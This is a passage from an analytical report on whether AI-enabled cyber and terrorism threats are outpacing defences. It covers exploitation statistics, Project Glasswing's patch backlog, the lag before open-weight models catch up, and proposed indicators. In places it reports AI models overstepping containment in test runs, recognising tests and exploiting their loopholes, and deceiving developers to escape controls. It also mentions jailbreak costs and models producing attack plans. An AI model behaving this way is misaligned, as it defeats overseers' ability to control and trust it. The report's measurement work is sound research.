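The ratio has also varied over a longer period. It peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025. The approximate counts behind the ratio come from Garrity's growth rates and the 884 newly exploited flaws VulnCheck (2026) recorded for 2025.

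| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws, of any age | 434 | 450 | 495 |
| Flaws published | 22,800 | 24,400 | 35,400 |
| Ratio | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

In a year, the number of published flaws rose by about 55%, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by about 14%. This is more reassuring than if both had grown at the same rate.

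It is fairer to take the flaws published in one period and count how many of them attackers later used. CyberScoop reports that attackers used 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1%. But attackers had only a few weeks to exploit flaws published that December, so Garrity also counted how many flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication. That count was roughly 200 for flaws published in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, so the extra flaws had barely raised the number exploited early.

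Attackers became faster at exploiting the flaws they chose. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, so they gained speed after publication, when they can learn from the announcement and the patch.

Figures that run later into the year are less reassuring. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig reports that the group counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about 67% in the monthly rate. Talos found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose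 37% over a year, while published flaws rose 105%.

The three growth estimates (14%, 37% and 67%) differ because they use different lists and periods. All are well below the growth in published flaws over the same year, but none covers the autumn. If the 1.4% ratio still held in mid-November, attackers would have begun exploiting about 1,400 flaws in 2026, about 900 of them since June. Zero Day Clock found only 674 new listings in several catalogues by the end of August. It seems more likely that people have applied a mid-year ratio to a November total than that exploitation rose so sharply.

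These counts don't measure the number of attacks, because attackers can use one flaw against a single company or thousands. Verizon's finding that a growing share of break-ins start with a software flaw is a better sign of how much flaws matter.

Attackers do not seem unusually drawn to flaws that AI discovers. Garrity found that they had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. This could be because many of the flaws AI finds are unimportant, or because defenders who use AI fix the flaws they find in time. These explanations have opposite implications for how useful AI is for defence, and the exploitation rate alone is not enough to tell which is right.

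### Project Glasswing's backlog

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they have a head start on attackers. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and reports the flaws it finds. Outsiders can count only the results of Anthropic's own search. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Microsoft and Cisco, for example, can quietly fix their own products without any entry in Anthropic's records.

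Anthropic's dashboard gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the reported flaws, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so the stages do not form a single sequence. Maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report many of the flaws they have confirmed.

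The sharpest criticism is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity. It relies on a separate ledger in which Anthropic lists individual flaws. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 217 were marked fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported but not marked fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The rest were duplicates, withdrawn reports and flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. Since early September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 possible flaws to its total, but only 15 more ledger entries had been marked fixed.

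VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, a fix rate of less than 0.6%. That comparison is unfair to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws nobody has reported to them. The ledger marks as fixed about 4% of the flaws that maintainers knew about. The share is 12% using the dashboard's figures.

Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment, but the dashboard addresses several of the criticisms. It lists 629 patches, nearly three times as many as the ledger. The ledger withholds details of a flaw until the flaw's disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws, and calls patches a "lagging indicator" because they take a long time to create. It also says some maintainers release fixes without announcing them.

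Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, reported that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 disclosed flaws. By November, the share fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, as Anthropic's argument about lag would predict. But the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers were patching a little over 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic was reporting about 700. At that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

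Some reports in the backlog don't need a patch. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Poireault, 19 of the 34 that Stenberg had examined were not security flaws, and 6 were real but of low severity. VulnCheck sees this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are valid. The two figures describe different groups, because the 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms checked. Anthropic also counts a flaw as valid if someone had already reported it or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so a high rate doesn't rule out a lot of wasted work for maintainers.

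VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker. It counted a rise from 2 to 1,670 duplicates in the ledger in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing flaws that were still waiting there. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many were duplicates of Anthropic's own other findings, so the rise reflects poor record-keeping more than other people finding the flaws first. VulnCheck also sells data on which flaws attackers use, so it benefits if customers believe that most flaws can wait.

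Companies that control their own software appear to do much better than volunteers at fixing flaws. They can assign paid engineers to the work, while many open-source projects depend on people's spare time. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, contained over five times as many patches as usual and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has since fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). More patches do not prove that a company is keeping up, since it may also be finding more flaws.

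Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days to fix the more serious flaws before Anthropic publishes them and 45 days to fix the rest, down from 90. EconoTimes reports that the 30-day limit will start in January 2027. A shorter limit puts pressure on maintainers and leaves attackers less time to find the flaw themselves. But if the patch is late, publishing the flaw helps attackers, and withholding it makes the deadline meaningless. According to Garrity, by July Anthropic had left more than 150 flaws unpublished past the old 90-day limit.

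### How much time the open-weight lag gives

Defenders need to use a new AI ability before downloadable, open-weight models match it, so they have roughly as long as those models take to catch up.

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, shorter than its earlier estimate of 6 to 10. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) agrees with the upper end of AISI's newer range. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) found a lag of about three months for the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about six for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Raschka used general benchmark scores, while Epoch AI measured hacking ability directly, so his three-month figure may understate the lag in hacking.

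The table applies each estimate to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September.

| Estimate | Lag in months | Open-weight match for Mythos Preview | Open-weight match for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier | 6–10 | October 2026 to February 2027 | March to July 2027 |
| AISI, newer | 4–7 | August to November 2026 | January to April 2027 |
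| Epoch AI | 6–7 | October to November 2026 | March to April 2027 |
| Raschka, best open-weight model | 3 | July 2026 | December 2026 |

These dates are projections from typical lags, so a particular ability may spread faster or slower. The dates fit the NCSC's expectation that downloadable models will match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. By every estimate except AISI's earlier one, the head start Glasswing gave defenders would have been over by the end of November. At the start of that month, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported.

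Measured repair times are about as long as the lag. In October, the credit-rating firm Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to a headline in the magazine that published Poireault's article. If maintainers use all of Anthropic's old 90-day limit and organisations then take three months to install the patch, the process takes six months. The new 30-day limit would cut it to four. Both totals are within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for the lag, but longer than the lag Raschka found. Neither total includes the time a flaw waits for someone to check it.

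Installation is therefore the step where the most time can be saved. The US government's cyber-security agency now recommends patching in as little as three days when, for instance, attackers are already using a flaw or can automate its use. An organisation that met that target would cut the six months to about three months, even if maintainers worked no faster.

The lag overstates how much time defenders have, because some attackers can get past a closed model's safeguards and others do not need the newest abilities. But defenders with access to the best closed models keep an advantage even after the lag has passed, because those models will have improved by then. If hacking time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

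### When more investment favours defenders

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that equal increases in effort by both sides can first help attackers and later help defenders. Murphy and Stone explain why. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed. When both sides look at only a small part of a program, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds still works. But a program that does not change has a limited number of flaws, so if both sides search thoroughly enough, the defender will have found almost everything the attacker finds.

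A simple version of the argument shows where the balance turns. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The expected number that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is:

usable flaws = N × p × (1 − p)

This number rises with p until each side finds half the flaws, then falls. AI raises p for both sides, so whether it helps or hurts depends on how high p already was.

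The formula assumes that a flaw disappears as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch and the organisation has to install it. If that happens for only a share u of the flaws the defender finds, the number becomes:

usable flaws = N × p × (1 − u × p)

The turning point moves to p = 1 / (2u). If u is half or less, the turning point is at or above p = 1, where both sides find every flaw, so any improvement in both sides' searching helps the attacker.

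| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws out of 1,000, all repairs installed | Usable flaws out of 1,000, half of repairs installed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 30% | 210 | 255 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 70% | 210 | 455 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |

Murphy and Stone argue that many real organisations resemble the last column. They use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations with old software, few security staff and slow patching. In a survey they cite, only 40% of British businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

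Such firms have had some reason to economise, because skilled attackers are scarce and leave a target alone if breaking in costs more than it is likely to earn. If a successful attack on a small firm earns $5,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds, an attempt is worth $500 on average. An attempt by a human team that costs $2,000 would lose money. An attempt by an AI agent that costs $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's hardest range, would make a profit, even if the firm's defences had not changed.

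Murphy and Stone expect these firms to respond late, because companies tend to raise security spending after an attack. By the time they match today's best defenders, AI may have made attackers so much faster that this level of security is no longer adequate.

Murphy and Stone partly accept the hopeful reply that small organisations do not have to find flaws themselves. These organisations use phones, browsers and cloud services from companies that constantly search for flaws and can install many patches automatically. This protection does not extend to software that a firm has written or customised for itself. How many organisations remain in the last column therefore depends a good deal on how much of their software someone else keeps up to date.

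The assumption that a program does not change is also doubtful. Murphy and Stone cite the researcher Andrew Lohn, who predicts that AI will lead to more products to defend, and more complex ones. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to end eventually, as it should if the number of flaws is fixed. But new code restarts the search for flaws, and attackers have the advantage early in that search.

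### Paying for discovery or repair

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat discovery and repair as separate investments by a defender. In a Stackelberg model, one side moves first and the other responds. The defender first chooses how fast to find and neutralise weaknesses (the rate m) and how fast to end a successful break-in (the rate μ). The attacker sees these choices and decides how much effort to put into searching.

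Attackers search harder when a break-in is more valuable to them, when searching is more productive, and when it costs less. The model combines these into a single number, θ, which is value times productivity divided by cost. If the attacker responds in the most profitable way, then:

chance of a break-in = 1 − √(mμ / θ)

The chance is zero once mμ reaches θ, because attacking no longer pays. The average time a system spends under an attacker's control is this chance divided by μ. With θ set to 4, as in the paper's main examples, the formulas give:

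| Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of a break-in | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the rate of discovery or the rate of repair reduces the chance of a break-in equally, but doubling the repair rate also halves how long each break-in lasts. In some cases, cheaper repair shortens break-ins without making them rarer, because the defender responds by spending less on discovery. Counts of successful attacks would then show no improvement even though the damage had fallen.

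In the model, a defence that deters every attack can stop doing so when attacks become cheaper. If AI halves the attacker's cost, θ doubles from 4 to 8, and a defender with both rates at 2 goes from deterring every attack to facing a 29% chance of a break-in. To deter attackers again, the defender would have to raise both rates by about 41%. The defender may decide that this costs more than the attacks do and accept some of them.

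Majumdar and Chavan wrote about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. They did not fit their numbers to real data, so their model can show how the choices interact but not how much to spend. It assumes that a discovery counts for the defender only once the weakness has been neutralised, which is especially relevant to Glasswing. By that standard, Anthropic's result for open-source software is closer to 629 than to 37,966, and another AI model that finds flaws would add little until more people can check and repair them.

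### What AI might add to the cost of crime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate how much cybercrime a powerful model could add in a year if anyone could use it through a public service. They use Mythos Preview as their example, although Anthropic restricted access to it. They start from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, divide this among ten kinds of attack, and calculate the expected harm from each. They then assume that AI increases the number of attempts and, for all but the most sophisticated attacks, the chance of success.

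The extra harm totals $67.9 billion a year. About $49.7 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, payment fraud and simple malicious software, and $18.2 billion from more skilled attacks.

These figures assume that AI does nothing for defenders. Anterola and colleagues then test what happens if AI defence prevents part of the extra harm from the common crimes:

| Extra harm from common crimes that AI defence prevents | Total extra harm per year |
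|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |

The answer changes more than twofold depending on the assumption about defence, even when the model's capabilities stay the same. Anterola and colleagues think AI defence is most mature against these common crimes, so the higher figures may be too pessimistic. But they call this their own judgement and cite no measurement for it.

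Other inputs are even less certain. The 90% confidence interval for the $500 billion starting point runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the results rise or fall in proportion. With no help from AI defence, the extra harm could be from about $14 billion to $136 billion, before allowing for errors in other inputs. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative and rely only on the broader conclusion that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in expected harm. To keep the added harm below that amount, the model's maker would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them. An open-weight release would give them more access than a public service.

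Beyond reducing the extra crime, AI defence might also prevent some of the $500 billion in crime that would happen without AI, a benefit the calculation leaves out. Preventing 14% of that $500 billion would save $70 billion, slightly more than all the extra harm. Nobody has measured how much of it AI defence prevents, so the model cannot show whether AI raises or lowers the total cost of cybercrime.

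## Measurements that would show the gap closing or growing

Nobody knows how much harm AI prevents, so no single measurement can settle whether threats are outgrowing defences. Several figures, tracked over a few years, could show whether the gap is closing or growing for particular threats. Most publishers collect these figures for other purposes, and some figures are much more informative than others.

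### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator compares a threat with the defence meant for it. AISI's time horizons measure only what models can do, and a count of safety frameworks reflects only company promises, so neither shows whether people are better protected. The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is more informative because it depends on both the attackers' methods and the strength of the safeguards.

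The publisher also has to repeat the measurement in the same way. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two studies of AI and biological weapons. Mouton, Lucas and Guest found in 2024 that AI gave no statistically significant help with planning a biological attack, while Brent and McKelvey concluded in December 2025 that current models increase the risk. Because the two studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, changes in the models may explain only part of the apparent growth in the threat, or none of it.

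Repeating the same measurement over time gets harder once models pass every test. AISI replaced its cyber range The Last Ones with Zero Energy but can't say how much harder the new range is, so results from the two can't be combined into one trend. Testers can avoid this by running the same few models on both tests before retiring the old one, much as exam boards do when they introduce a new exam.

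A company should not be able to improve its figure without improving safety. Suppose a company has made ten safety promises and outsiders have checked four. If it drops five of the unchecked ones, the share that outsiders have checked rises from 40% to 80%. Companies do drop promises. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy used to list serious cyberattacks as a danger it had not yet set a threshold for, and that the February 2026 version dropped the category without setting one. Researchers can prevent this by scoring every company against a fixed list, as they did for the White House commitments.

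Choices made in good faith can distort a figure too. Researchers at Harvard run the AI Observatory, an independent record of how people use AI, based on 85,633 turns of conversation that users agreed to share. According to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*, Anthropic's method for reporting on AI use would have filtered out 48% of the Observatory's conversations, and company reports overrepresent work-related use as a result. Models can also distort their own test scores. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to recognise a test and to exploit loopholes in it, so a score can rise without any improvement in the model or its safeguards.

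Finally, the publisher should say what a change would mean before anyone knows the result. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters predicted when a government would restrict the release of a dangerous model. Some thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that such models had arrived and that governments would soon act. Others thought voluntary restraint made government action less necessary. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but only after their release, so the event did not meet the criterion the institute had set. Without that criterion, the forecasters who expected early action could have claimed to be right.

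### Nine indicators to watch

Seven of the nine indicators in the table have at least a partial value, and nobody publishes the other two. One of the seven comes from Tech Against Terrorism, which tested how willing AI models are to help terrorists and how useful their help would be. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, reports that "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered to no longer refuse requests, have almost no guardrails.

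The fourth column gives the change that would suggest the gap is closing. The opposite change would suggest that it is growing.

| Indicator | Publisher | Latest value | Closing if it | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag minus repair time | AISI and Epoch AI for the lag, Moody's for installing patches | About −2 to +1 months | Rises | An average hides the slowest organisations |
| Number of flaws newly exploited | VulnCheck | 495 in the first half of 2026 | Falls | One flaw may affect one victim or thousands |
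| Cost to break the weakest capable model | Timm and colleagues | $58 | Rises | Someone must decide which models are capable enough |
| AI-related losses per user | FBI for losses, nobody for matching users | $893 million in 2025, users uncounted | Falls | Victims often can't tell that criminals used AI |
| Serious containment failures per test run | AISI, once | 10 of 122 runs | Falls | Models may recognise the test |
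| Share of promised measures checked by outsiders | Nobody | Unknown | Rises | A company can raise it by promising less |
| Safety effort as a share of research | Nobody | Unknown | Rises | A company can relabel existing work |
| Novices' laboratory success with AI compared with the internet alone | Active Site, once | No significant difference in mid-2025 | Stays level as models improve | Results describe models that are already old |
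| Share of models that fail a terrorism test | Tech Against Terrorism | Three in five | Falls | An attacker needs only one model that fails |

None of the nine measurements passes every test. The jailbreak price comes close, because FAR.AI published its method, works independently of the companies it tests and can run the same search on new models. The count of exploited flaws has the longest record, but it includes attacks that did not involve AI. The share of research devoted to safety is the weakest measurement, since it can rise when a company relabels staff and fall while safety work is growing.

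The rate of containment failures depends heavily on the denominator. AISI's models overstepped in about 8% of runs of a single hard exercise. Anthropic's four incidents are a negligible share of the 481 million records it scanned, but most of those records probably gave the model little opportunity to attack anything. A fair rate would divide by only the runs in which a model had both a reason to overstep and a way to do it.

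This indicator could also cover organisations that don't build models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that much of the near-term cyber risk from AI comes from poor containment and deployment, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems. It also argues that regulators focus on the terms of a model's release and give too little attention to how people deploy it. A bank that uses AI agents could record how often they exceed their permissions, and an industry body could publish the combined rate.

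Losses per user are hard to calculate. Bengio and colleagues report that 700 million or more people use leading AI systems every week. Dividing the FBI's $893 million in reported losses by that number gives about $1.30 per user, but this compares mostly American losses with users worldwide. The result would also change if victims became more willing to report crimes.

Counts of past harm also leave out any kind of attack that has never happened, however likely it has become. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls people's tendency to infer future risks only from what they have already experienced the Lucretius problem. It proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine scenarios of catastrophe before they estimate probabilities. Tests of novices and of terrorism partly make up for the omission because they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but they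 cover only dangers that somebody thought to test.

### One pair worked through

The open-weight lag and the time it takes to repair flaws make the most natural pair, because both are in months. Subtracting repair time from the lag gives the spare time that defenders have left. The following example uses invented numbers and three assumptions:

- Defenders get a closed model on the day it gains a new hacking ability, and they find every flaw it can find straight away.
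- Attackers cannot use the closed model, but they start exploiting the flaws on the day an open-weight model matches it.
- Repair takes five months, from the discovery of a flaw to the installation of the patch.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | 8 months | 5 months |
| Repair time | 5 months | 5 months |
| Spare time | 3 months | None |

Suppose defenders take five months to complete a repair, and the time available to them falls from eight months to five. They lose their entire three-month margin, but a report on repair times alone would show no change. If they had cut repair time to four months, the same report would show a 20% improvement, even though their margin had shrunk to one month. They would have had to finish in two months to keep their original margin.

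The average can also mislead. Suppose half of organisations take three months to repair a flaw and half take seven, so the average is still five. With a lag of eight months, everyone finishes in time. If the lag falls to five, the slower half is exposed for two months, but the average spare time is zero, which suggests that defenders are just keeping up. The share of organisations that finish before the lag runs out would show this exposure better, since it falls from 100% to 50% in this example.

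AISI currently estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, a range as wide as the whole change in the example, and estimates from different researchers differ by about as much. A single new figure therefore can't show that spare time has shrunk. Two or three changes in the same direction, from one publisher using one method, would be fairly good evidence that it has.

Defenders may also get the closed model late. If its maker withholds it from them for two months, that also shortens the spare time by two months. Early access helps only people who use it. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post, describes a thought experiment in which the best open-weight model is always two years behind the best closed one, and businesses throughout the economy use the closed model to watch for attacks. In that scenario, an attacker with the weaker model has little chance of causing serious harm unnoticed.

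The post proposes that developers disclose the threats a model would make possible and release its parameters only once society has protected itself against them. In the example, the lag would then last at least as long as repairs take, so spare time could not fall below zero. This would hold only if every developer with a comparable model agreed to wait. The present lag is closer to five months than two years.

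### Why a single score misleads

Combining the indicators into a single yearly number can hide poor results on the most serious risks. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, for example, include an overall grade and grades for six domains. Anthropic received a C+ overall but a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers the worst outcomes.

An overall grade depends on how much each domain counts. When the letters are converted to numbers on the institute's scale, Anthropic's six domain grades average 2.55. If existential safety counted for half the total and the other five domains split the rest equally, the average would be 2.05, about a C. If existential safety didn't count at all, it would be 2.8, slightly better than a B−. People who think catastrophe is the main danger and people who think it is a distraction could each defend their own weights, so the overall grade would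 mostly reflect the grader's view.

Weighting the domains differently can also change the ranking. xAI did better than Z.ai on risk assessment and safety frameworks, Z.ai did better on current harms, and they got the same grades in the other three domains. Z.ai ranks higher with equal weights, but xAI would rank higher if current harms counted for much less, even if neither company changed its practices.

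An average also hides an area with no defence. Suppose five kinds of threat each cause 20 units of expected harm a year. Companies improve their protection against four of them from a C to a B, which halves the harm from each. They neglect the fifth, where their grade falls from a D to an F and harm grows sixfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Harm from the four defended threats | 80 | 40 |
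| Harm from the neglected threat | 20 | 120 |
| Total harm | 100 | 160 |

The average grade rises by a third while total harm rises by 60%. F is the lowest grade, so once the neglected area reaches it, even a hundredfold increase in harm there would not lower the score further. Attackers can make this worse by moving to the area with the weakest defences.

Adding up expected harm would avoid this problem, because the only weight it needs is a conversion rate between dollars and deaths. Anterola and colleagues take this approach to compare companies' danger thresholds. They can estimate the harm from cybercrime, with wide margins of error, but they found too little evidence to do the same for biology. A total would therefore leave out one of the threats that could matter most, and a reader who saw only the total might not notice. Publishing the indicators side by side, with missing values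 marked, is less convenient but more honest about what is unknown.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

A major attack would affect opinion far more than any of these indicators. In October 2026, the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the premise that such an attack has already happened and works backwards to examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions, which cover cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The Belfer Center describes the work as drawing on safety science and on three years of criminal misuse of leading models.

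Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, explained the reasoning behind the study in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The study defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds it borrowed from laws on advanced AI. Casper thinks the method of attack and the type of AI involved are both predictable. The attack would likely be biological, chemical or cyber, which companies and government institutes already test for, and the AI would probably be either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

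These forecasts describe how an attack would happen. The claim about the gap is about whether threats are outpacing protection, so it can be right even if a forecast is wrong.

| What happens | Casper's forecast | The claim that threats are outpacing safety efforts |
|---|---|---|
| A major attack using a closed model with poor safeguards | Right | Supported, but mainly for careless companies, since better safeguards were available |
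| A major attack using an open-weight model | Right | Supported, since attackers had the ability before defences were ready |
| A major attack using a closed model with strong safeguards | Wrong | Strongly supported, since the best available protection failed |
| A mass bombing planned with AI | Wrong about the method | Partly supported, since companies had prepared for other threats |
| Several years without a major attack | Untested | Slightly weakened |

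Even the third case would be better evidence of the gap's size than of its growth, because one attack shows only that defences were inadequate on one day. The absence of an attack is even weaker evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual chance of a major attack is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. A year without an attack should lower the analyst's probability for the 20% figure only from 50% to 46%, whereas a year with one should raise it to 80%.

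Investigators would also have to identify which model the attackers used. A company that runs a closed model can search its records, but an open-weight model on a terrorist's laptop may leave no trace. The known cases would then overrepresent closed models, and the forecast about open-weight models would be hard to check.

A cyberattack can cause $1 billion in damage without killing anyone, as the ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover did if the £1.9 billion estimate is right. Under the definition, an AI-assisted attack of that size would count as a major event if terrorists carried it out but not if ordinary criminals did, although the damage and the failure of defence would be the same. It is also unclear whether an attack is "AI-enabled" when the attacker asks a chatbot something that a search engine would have answered.

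Some specialists think the focus on biological, chemical and cyber attacks is too narrow. An opinion article published by Breaking Defense (2026) in September argued that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as about equally important and hire terrorism experts. A November test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US government programmes for Congress, supported that view. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for attacks in the test, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. Carrying out an attack takes much more than a viable plan, but if the office repeated the test every year with the same requests, the share that produced such a plan would be a useful tenth indicator.

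There may also be no dramatic first event. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, forecasts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Juelich, who also co-wrote the pre-mortem, has evidence consistent with this. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told her in 2025 and 2026 that the group had begun using AI years earlier, and it now does so in combat as well as in everyday work. If AI helped such a group kill ten more people in each of twenty attacks, 200 more people would die, even if no single attack passed the threshold of 50. An annual count of deaths in attacks where investigators found evidence of AI use would capture this, although it would miss some cases.

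### What the new laws will reveal

Incident reports and audits required by law could fill some of the blanks in the table, but slowly. California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of these reports, so the first comparison between years will be possible in 2028. New York's reporting duty begins in January 2027, and its first full year of data will also be complete in 2028.

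The Californian count may be close to zero even in a bad year. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Most of the known break-ins by models under test in 2026 would probably not count under either rule. A low figure would therefore be a poor measure of containment, but a company could still quote it as reassurance.

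The EU's code of practice is better suited to counting such failures. Companies that sign it agree to report serious cyber-security breaches involving their models to the European Commission's AI Office, normally within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. But the code doesn't require the AI Office to publish those reports. The AI Office may therefore have the most useful count of any regulator but reveal the least to outsiders.

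Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These could finally show what share of a company's promised measures outsiders have checked, at least for the promises the law covers. A comparison requires two rounds of audits, so it won't be possible until 2029. If hacking time horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would grow about 40-fold between December 2026 and January 2029.

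Much will stay secret even then. California exempts individual incident reports from its public-records law, along with the summaries that companies send the state about risks from models they use internally. Companies can also black out parts of their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security if they explain in general terms what they removed and why. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it.

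SB 53 and the EU code also don't require companies to publish how much they spend on safety or how many test runs they carry out, and these omissions are harder to justify. Without the number of runs, outsiders can't calculate the rate of containment failures from a count, so a company that tests more will look worse than one that tests less. Publishing the number of runs would give attackers almost no useful information.
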